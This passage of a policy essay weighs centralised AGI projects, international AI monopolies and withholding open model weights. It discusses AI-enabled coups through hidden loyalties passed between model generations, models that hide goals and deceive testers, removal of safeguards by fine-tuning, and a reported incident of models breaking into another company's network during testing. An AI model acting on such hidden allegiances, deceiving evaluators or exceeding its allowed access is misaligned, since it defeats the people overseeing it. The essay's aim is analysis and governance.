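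They also deny that centralisation is inevitable. Training costs are rising, which favours fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could split the revenue and still make a profit. The government could also get closely involved through defence contracts. If one company pulled far ahead, regulators could make it offer rivals cheap access to its models or sell them the weights of its weaker ones.

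### Whether one failure is enough

Supporters of a merger reply that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists correction. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's arithmetic of many holders. If each project independently has a 10% chance of catastrophic failure, the chance that at least one of five fails this way is 41%.

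That calculation assumes that a single failure ruins everything. A defender of several projects can make the opposite assumption, that a single success is enough to save everyone. The first company to solve the problem might share its method, use its trustworthy AI to inspect other systems, or prove to regulators that safe development is commercially possible. Suppose that each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match the intended ones:

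| Assumption | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 40% | 92% |
| Every project must succeed | 40% | 1% |

The choice between these assumptions matters far more than any plausible error in the 40%. One success seems more likely to be enough while a faulty system can do only limited damage and developers have time to learn from each other. Once any system could design a weapon that kills billions, a single failure might be catastrophic. Sharing may also fail earlier than its defenders hope. A company might keep its safety method secret, few outsiders could check a claim of success, and customers may prefer a more capable system to a more trustworthy one.

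The figures also hold each project's chance of success constant, although merging might change it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful domestic rival would overtake it. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Having no domestic rivals would be a real advantage, but it would not remove the pressure from China, which is the reason most advocates give for starting the project.

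The weight of these replies depends on how likely misalignment is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and acknowledge that many people put it higher. If merging removed a fifth of that risk but added a three-percentage-point risk of an equally bad dictatorship, it would be harmful if the initial risk were 10% and beneficial if it were above 15%.

### How the controller could seize power

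Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is the most detailed challenge to the safe-controller premise. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The paper describes three ways AI far more capable than that of 2025 could remove this check.

- Open loyalty: an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. During a crisis, for example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for what to do when the two conflict.
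- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI project orders its automated researchers to give the next generation of systems a hidden allegiance. Each generation passes the allegiance to the next until the armed forces adopt one. Tests at the time of purchase may come too late, because the systems could already be able to deceive the testers.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves. They could take over military robots, secretly build their own weapons or plan a more conventional coup.

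A single national project makes all three easier. Outsiders would know too little about its methods to detect a hidden loyalty, and a project that audited itself might use AI systems that were already compromised. Competing developers' systems could no longer monitor each other. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so one flaw or hidden loyalty could spread to every system they used.

The evidence shows that such a coup is possible, but not how likely it is. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, and researchers have trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledged in April 2025 that existing methods produced crude, easily discovered deception. They also believe that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. They propose, among other measures, independent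 audits, several suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no individual may command enough robots to stage a coup.

Aschenbrenner shares their fear of a coup, but he expects it to come from a company's chief executive. He argues that the US already trusts one chain of command with nuclear weapons and does not restrain it by letting private companies build their own. The comparison is a good argument against leaving companies unsupervised, but a weaker defence of a government monopoly, because a president with nuclear weapons still needs other people to run the country. Aschenbrenner lists generals' refusal of illegal orders as a safeguard, but an army of obedient machines would remove it.

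Wide access to AI also has dangers. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post written after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, argues that such skills will spread to other developers and eventually to open models. The post says a smaller group could then disrupt vital systems at an opportune moment and exploit the confusion. *AI-Enabled Coups* partly anticipates this problem. It recommends giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, under the supervision of several independent bodies. It favors much wider access to strategic advice and much narrower access to military capabilities.

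A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the study *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup could also make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with force while removing people who might keep those systems under control. If so, merging AI projects does not simply trade the risk of misalignment against the risk of abuse of power, since concentrating power may increase both.

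Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that centralisation could reduce racing, improve security and leave more money for safety, but they advise governments to avoid it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### The case against building it in secret

A national project would probably operate in secret, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, argues that secrecy would make it less safe. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he describes how a company and the White House could gradually enter into a secret project without anyone planning it maliciously.

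The company's leaders hide their most capable system because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a shutdown. They tell the president, who can improve their security and discredit anyone who leaks. The White House then hesitates to consult outside experts because any of them might reveal the secret. That leaves a few dozen people to judge whether the system is trustworthy, under pressure to conclude that it is. They may lose control of the system if they trust it wrongly. Even if it is trustworthy, they hold unprecedented power and may be tempted to use it, perhaps to avoid prosecution for risks they took earlier.

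Kokotajlo once believed that openness would intensify the race and that the best protection was for well-meaning people to reach AGI first. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that even good people might abuse so much power. He also expects China to learn what is happening through espionage, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress.

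That example shows that a secret project can be hidden from a country's own overseers but not from its enemies. It does not show that publicity would have been harmless. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner under his proposal, which would keep the weights secret to limit the harm. Developers would publish what their best internal systems can do and explain publicly why they believe those systems are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to look for faults. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, although he is less sure of these policies than of the argument behind them.

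His distinction considerably weakens the secrecy premise. Thieves could run stolen weights, so the security case for hiding them is strong. A safety argument or a test score is much less useful to a thief, and publishing it lets people outside the project notice mistakes. Some results would still need to stay private, such as instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. Belfield adds that secrecy contributed to false alarms in the Cold War, including the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap", because too few people could challenge the claims.

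### Two designs for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development, and asks how to reduce the danger if it does. Drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven safety features:

- Reporting: staff must report dangerous capabilities, and the project protects whistleblowers and gives dissenters a formal hearing.
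- Pauses: any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, but a longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people.
- An expert board: Congress gives civilian specialists the legal power to block the training or internal use of a model.
- Auditing: one team checks whether the safety procedures work, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
- Foreign intelligence and crisis planning: a separate office tracks rivals' progress and prepares for events such as stolen weights or an attempted coup within the project.
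- Verification: a national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI.
- Limits on automated research: the board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how far they may accelerate the work.

Several of these measures have precedents. Toyota lets any production-line worker stop the line, and the US system for urgent intelligence warnings cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. The separation between intelligence staff and AI developers responds to the experience of several Manhattan Project scientists, who later came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take excessive risks.

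The interviews provide informed opinion about the design, but nobody has tested its features together in an AI project. The board would approve each step only after seeing a reasoned, evidence-based case that it was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to make such a case for systems much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project should expect to pause. A government that had merged its companies to win a race would find a pause hard to accept.

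She mostly sets aside the concentration of power. Her board would judge technical safety, while politicians would decide how to use the AI. The board might therefore stop the project from deploying a system that ignores orders, but have no authority over a safe, obedient system controlled by a president who wants to stay in office illegally.

Belfield tries to reduce that danger by bringing in other democracies. He proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading companies. Unlike a worldwide monopoly, it would exclude China. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resisting misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The purely national project ranks first for security but last for peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting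 misuse. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

The partnership would begin with one pilot model and grow only if that succeeded. Chipmakers might eventually sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership for a time, so that companies would have to join to work at the frontier. Allies would have some influence because the US needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, and talent from Britain and Canada. Belfield also expects allies' involvement to reassure China, since a surprise attack would be harder to keep secret with so many participants.

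Belfield thinks, however, that Washington would probably make the final decisions, and that allies would have a right to be consulted but no vote. Their main protection would be the threat to withdraw. That threat is strongest at the beginning, when the project needs their chips and money, and could have little force once the project has a superintelligent system running in an American data centre. Allies who wanted a lasting check would have to secure it before the first large training run, for example by insisting on chips that start a run only when every partner has approved it. Belfield describes that technology elsewhere in his paper, but as a way to stop chip smuggling rather than to restrain the United States.

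## An international monopoly on advanced AI

Some advocates of concentrated control would give it to a body that answers to many governments. In the strictest version, only that body could build the most capable AI, and every member government would stop anyone else on its territory from trying. This would avoid one danger of a national project, which is that a single president would command it. But the monopoly would work only if rival powers accepted it, and the best-known attempt at such an arrangement failed because they did not.

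### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the negotiations, mostly from the American side because historians know less about the Soviet one.

Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed design, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in March 1946. They assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw material for bombs, run the mines and refineries, and hold a monopoly on every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants under its licence, using fuel "denatured" so that nobody could turn it into weapons. Denaturing cannot ensure this, although experts of the time believed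 it could. The authority would spread its own plants among countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June. It returned mining and refining to private industry. The authority would own or manage only the activities that could threaten world security, and would license or inspect the rest. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a very different proposal.

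| Issue | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | After international controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country sets penalties in its own law |
| International bodies | An authority that owns dangerous facilities | Two committees, for sharing information and checking compliance |

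Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian government, Evatt reported that under Baruch's terms the US would stop making bombs only once a control system was operating and penalties were in place. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the US could still withdraw and lose little. Gromyko wanted the US to disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

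In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

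### Where the comparison with AI holds

Atomic energy in 1946 resembled AI in that it promised great benefits and great harm, the science was moving quickly, and governments feared an arms race. Most of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list make a monopoly on AI harder to achieve. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies develop AI and already sell it around the world. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from building more bombs, but nobody has identified a point at which better AI stops giving a country an advantage. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, and AI has had no comparable demonstration.

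In one respect, limits on AI may be easier to agree on than limits on nuclear weapons were. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case against secret AI projects appears above, points out in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them. With AI, a government could lose control of its own system, or the country could lose its democracy to whoever commands it. If its leaders believe in the danger, the leading country therefore has a selfish reason to accept limits. The US had no such reason in 1946.

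The later history of nuclear weapons also bears on the premise that there is no alternative to a monopoly, because the world had to manage without one. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts how the International Atomic Energy Agency took up partial measures from 1957, and suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons now has 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

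Whether that record is good enough for AI depends on how many failures the world could survive. The world has lived with several unwelcome nuclear powers because a state can own a bomb without using it. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, a treaty that failed as often would not be safe enough.

### Three plans for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the closest AI equivalent to the atomic authority. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train a model with more than a set amount of computing. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs and would restrict AI chip exports to countries that did not comply. MAGIC would first try to build provably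 safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop if it could not.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a monopoly is necessary. Its summary says that halting unchecked AGI "requires monopolization of development", but its conclusion does not endorse MAGIC as the only solution. The stronger claim rests on the argument that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. That argument supports controlling training, which the worldwide ban on large runs would already do. A central laboratory is necessary only if someone is to continue development while everyone else stops. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separate the halt from the joint project. In their draft agreement, a coalition led by the US and China halts dangerous development, and a joint project appears only among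 the conditions for ending the halt.

Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single laboratory could slow down safety research, since a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. As a fallback, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They leave political feasibility aside.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the US most of the control to make an international project more feasible. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China and Taiwan could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies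 to develop AGI.

The full treaty text in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would let members train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approved and inspectors checked that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Non-member countries that respected the 10²⁷ FLOP limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and promises that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that did not would lose all AI-related trade.

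Voting power would depend on investment. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The US could therefore decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes.

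Forethought's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, but the treaty text omits this condition, which could let the US make major decisions alone. Companies may buy equity but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the other 77% counted, the US would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. With the founders' condition, it would also need five other founders to agree.

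Forethought's note presents the monopoly as preferable rather than necessary. Its author thinks most of the gains would come from combining a monopoly, even a short one, with limits on the leading country's power. A project without close competitors could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage. But the author holds this view tentatively and considers regulated private development a serious alternative. The author has since become more hesitant, because AI may speed up its own development less than once expected and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

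AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", rejects a monopoly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and inspect each other's data centres. They also agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Each still regulates its own companies. Developers publish their research, which helps companies in other countries catch up.

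The authors call this the least bad plan they know of, so they aren't claiming that a monopoly is necessary or that their plan is the only option. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that even several frontier companies would be "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they were all in one country, because its government could nationalise them.

Plan A does concentrate a different kind of power. Many companies could compete to sell AI, but the US and Chinese governments would decide who receives advanced chips and how capable anyone's AI may become. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, describes other countries as observers with barely a vote.

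### A joint project as the way out of a ban

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke considers how an international limit on AI training should end. One possible condition for ending it is that governments first create a joint development project. Other developers would remain under the original limit, so the project's staff could divide their effort between capability and safety without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

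Finke rates each possible condition on four qualities. A joint project scores high on verifiability, because everyone could see whether it existed. It scores medium on accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, because a project could exist for years without its researchers learning how to build safe AI. It scores low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty. These ratings are Finke's own qualitative judgments.

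The sovereignty problem could keep the ban in force long after it had served its purpose. A successful project might become powerful relative to any one of its member states, so few governments would want to create it. If the treaty also required a particular country to join, that country could prolong the restrictions for everyone by refusing.

Finke recommends a different way to end the limits. They would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The plan still requires an international body, but that body would not need to build AI.

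### Hidden projects and countries that stay out

All three plans would police AI development mainly through computing power, because chips are easier to find than ideas. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most of these chips are in enormous data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

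A rough check is possible using Kokotajlo's own rule of thumb, a guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes AI research about three times slower. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would take roughly seven years to make the progress it could make in one year with all the chips. That is the right order of magnitude, but the calculation leaves out two advantages of cheating. The hidden project could copy the methods that Plan A requires everyone else to publish, and it could keep going after the legal projects had stopped at the agreed ceiling.

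The second advantage limits how long any pause can last. Kokotajlo's plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but *Introducing Plan A* cites the hidden chips as a reason to finish within a decade or two. Governments might therefore have to choose between building superintelligence before they knew how to control it and waiting while a secret project caught up.

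Better algorithms weaken a computing limit in a similar way, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within ten years to stop the same model, and inspectors would have to watch many more computers, including much smaller ones. Once a university's machines were powerful enough to train a dangerous system, inspection could no longer guarantee compliance. A monopoly enforced through chips can therefore delay the training of dangerous systems elsewhere, but its advocates need a plan for what to do during the delay.

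China is the hardest case among countries that might stay out. Finke estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind the American ones. Without China, Forethought's project would have a lead rather than a monopoly, and Forethought warns that leaving China out could cause a race or a conflict. The threat to cut off trade might persuade a small country to join, but it could push a large one to build its own chips.

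In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Joining a consortium might expose sensitive research, constrain the armed forces and weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. Friedman is criticising Plan A, which treats China as an equal partner. The objection is stronger against a project in which the US holds 52% of the votes.

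Plan A answers the question of who takes the first risk better than Baruch did, because both sides would open their data centres to inspection. It also prepares for the agreement to collapse. Kokotajlo estimates that the renewed race would run about ten times faster if computing power had grown a hundredfold during the agreement, so he would give each side the means to destroy the other's new data centres, either through remote switches or by building the centres in third countries. This would return both sides roughly to their starting positions if they used those means in a crisis and neither mistook the destruction for the start of a war.

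### A project that becomes a world government

An international monopoly could achieve everything its founders intended and still leave the world with a ruler that nobody could remove, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains. If the project solves alignment, its governing board decides whose wishes the AI follows. If AI research also accelerates enough, the project reaches superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. It could then build an army of machines, disarm other states and sabotage any rival project. Other countries would regain power only if the project chose to return it. The project would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if its founding treaty never mentioned world government.

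Nobody can yet rule out this outcome, though Forethought does not predict it. Whether it happens depends on how fast and how far AI improves, and on whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. International membership makes the project harder to restrain from outside. A government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful, and foreign suppliers can threaten to stop selling chipmaking machines to a single country. A consortium that included all those suppliers would have more military power and fewer outsiders able to restrain it, so its members would have to restrain it from within.

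Forethought proposes several internal checks. A group of democracies would share control, so that if one turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Each country's voting weight would be fixed, because a country might otherwise outvote the rest by creating digital citizens. Outsiders would receive benefits and guarantees, which would also give them less reason to steal the AI or attack the project. The arrangement would be temporary.

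Forethought's summary of the project backs these rules with physical controls, most of which the treaty text omits. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and each founder could shut down all of the data centres. Each founder would also hold one piece of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. These controls are more convincing than the voting rules because they could work even if the US ignored a vote. But a data centre needs unlocked weights to run a model, so the hardware would also have to prevent the host country from copying them. Forethought also doubts that the US would accept the shutdown switches, and suggests that each founder might instead be able to destroy only its own chips, which would leave the American share running.

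The time limit is the weakest of these protections. The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But a premise of the world government argument is that the project could gain overwhelming power soon after AGI. By the deadline, the smaller members might be negotiating with a partner that no longer needed their consent. They would be safer if the founders had to put the permanent rules in place before the project trained its most capable systems.

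Kokotajlo's answer is to have frontier companies in several countries instead of a single project, with foreign inspectors in the research data centres and published training methods. Outsiders would then have a better chance of noticing an AI with a hidden loyalty. This is good protection against one ambitious president or chief executive, but weaker against the US and Chinese governments acting together, because no third country would control enough chips to resist them.

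Plan A also ends with a transfer of power to AI. In the scenario *Introducing Plan A* describes, governments become very certain that their AI is aligned and then give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. From then on, the premise that the controller is safe would depend on the AI's values as well as on any treaty. Kokotajlo thinks researchers would probably solve alignment if governments carried out the plan very well, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%.

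## Keeping model weights from the public

A milder proposal than a monopoly would let many companies train advanced AI but not let them publish the weights. The public could still use each model through its developer's service, so the proposal restricts access rather than concentrating control. Leading American companies already choose to keep the weights of most of their best models private. People disagree about whether safety requires this, and whether governments should force companies that would rather publish their weights to keep them private.

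### Two opposing arguments from 2023

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case for withholding weights. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the copies. Users can also train the model to do harmful things that the developer never tested for. Publishing the source code of ordinary software often helps defenders, because volunteers find bugs and users install the fixes. But flaws in AI models take longer to study and are harder to fix, and an attacker has no reason to install a safer version.

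The authors thought that open release had so far done more good than harm, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They thought such models might become safe to publish once society was better prepared.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) argued that restricting access to model weights would create its own danger. Anyone with the full model can retrain it for any purpose, while everyone else gets a limited service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, that difference could put a few companies beyond the control of any state. Rich organisations would train their own models and unscrupulous ones would steal them, leaving only ordinary people without full access. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead, and to protect sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA.

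Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during an internal test, according to a letter from five senators released by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The incident weakens his case against regulating development and also shows that a company can cause harm even if it keeps its weights private.

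### Measuring the added risk

Howard and Seger's group disagreed partly because neither had a measure of how much danger open weights add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step test of marginal risk and tried it on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
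| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or states find flaws to attack | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay for bug reports | Platforms can remove images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known successful misuse of open models | Non-experts can make images easily, and real people have suffered |
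| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Poorly, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models already released |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake images. It also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. That did not prove the studies wrong, but none of the six could show by itself that open models had made society less safe.

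The test does not weigh the benefits of release or cover unforeseen dangers, as its authors acknowledge. The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% and each new open model adds half a percentage point. No single release looks alarming compared with the one before, but after ten releases the chance has risen from 1% to 6%.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with the previous open model to see what withholding it would achieve. A government writing a lasting rule needs to know what withholding the whole series of models would have achieved, which requires a comparison with the starting point, before any of them was released. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares a model called Beam with twelve open models on biological weapons and rates its effect on that risk as "Limited". Even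 if that rating is correct, it is little evidence of the combined effect of all thirteen models.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration based its advice to the US president on marginal risk. It counted a risk only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed models, it exceeded the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and future releases would add to what existing open models already made possible.

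NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It concluded that no model at the time, open or closed, helped people make biological or chemical weapons more than information already on the internet did. The added cyber risk was unclear. NTIA advised the government to monitor the technology and prepare to act, but not to restrict open weights yet.

NTIA recognised that proof of danger might come only after a model's release, when it would be too late to restrict it. It suggested treating the leading closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to gain similar abilities within months or years. This is sensible if someone tests the closed models thoroughly and the government can act before open models catch up.

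### Biological and cyber tests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI tried to solve the timing problem by testing how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could be made before publishing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The method measures what a malicious user could do after removing the safeguards, which a test of the original model would miss. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its researchers may not have found the most effective attack.

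Tests of later models found weak safeguards but did not prove harm. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open model from the Chinese company Z.ai answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. NTIA had also pointed out that building a biological weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment as well as information. None of these results shows how many more people could carry out an attack.

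The cyber evidence is stronger, because testers can watch a model break into a system. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when asked to build attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused no offensive cyber tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The results may differ because the testers worded the tasks differently. The difference matters little for open weights, since users can remove the refusals.

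In July 2026, the danger from open models was still limited by their capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, covers an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. However, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access.

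Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. The model card *GLM-5.3* reports that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks, although the two share a base model and differ only in later training. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before they send the update to users. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

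Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the added cyber risk needs revising. By October 2026 anyone could download a model that built attacks cheaply, whereas two years earlier they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for security flaws. However, the model's ability was shown in a laboratory, and that does not establish how often criminals use such models or whether they would have managed without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

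### How long withholding works

If every leading developer withholds its weights, the protection lasts until an open model catches up. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding the closed model that matches the best open one and counting the months between their releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. AISI made its own estimate for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

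| Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. But CAISI found a larger gap overall than in hacking, while Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures suggest a smaller one, so the choice of skill does not fully explain the differences.

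The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private CAISI test GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Which closed models are counted matters as well. Raschka used publicly available ones, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

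For hacking, six to seven months is a better guide than three to how far open models lag behind closed ones, because it measures the lag in hacking ability itself. But it is an average from past releases, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws during it. If they fixed a tenth of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, they would fix 27% in three months and about half in six and a half months. At 2% a month, they would fix only 12% in six and a half months. The benefit repeats with each new model, since defenders can use every closed model before attackers get an open equivalent. This is a reply to the argument in Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the progress of open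 models has made the debate over restricting Anthropic's hacking-capable Mythos model pointless.

The Firefox result shows one limit to this reasoning, because an attacker who can build an exploit from a published fix does not need to discover the flaw. Finding flaws early is therefore not enough if updates reach users slowly. A delay of months may also be too short to prepare for biological attacks, which can require new laboratory controls or stocks of medicine. And any leading developer could end the delay for everyone by publishing a frontier model's weights.

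### When the leading open models are Chinese

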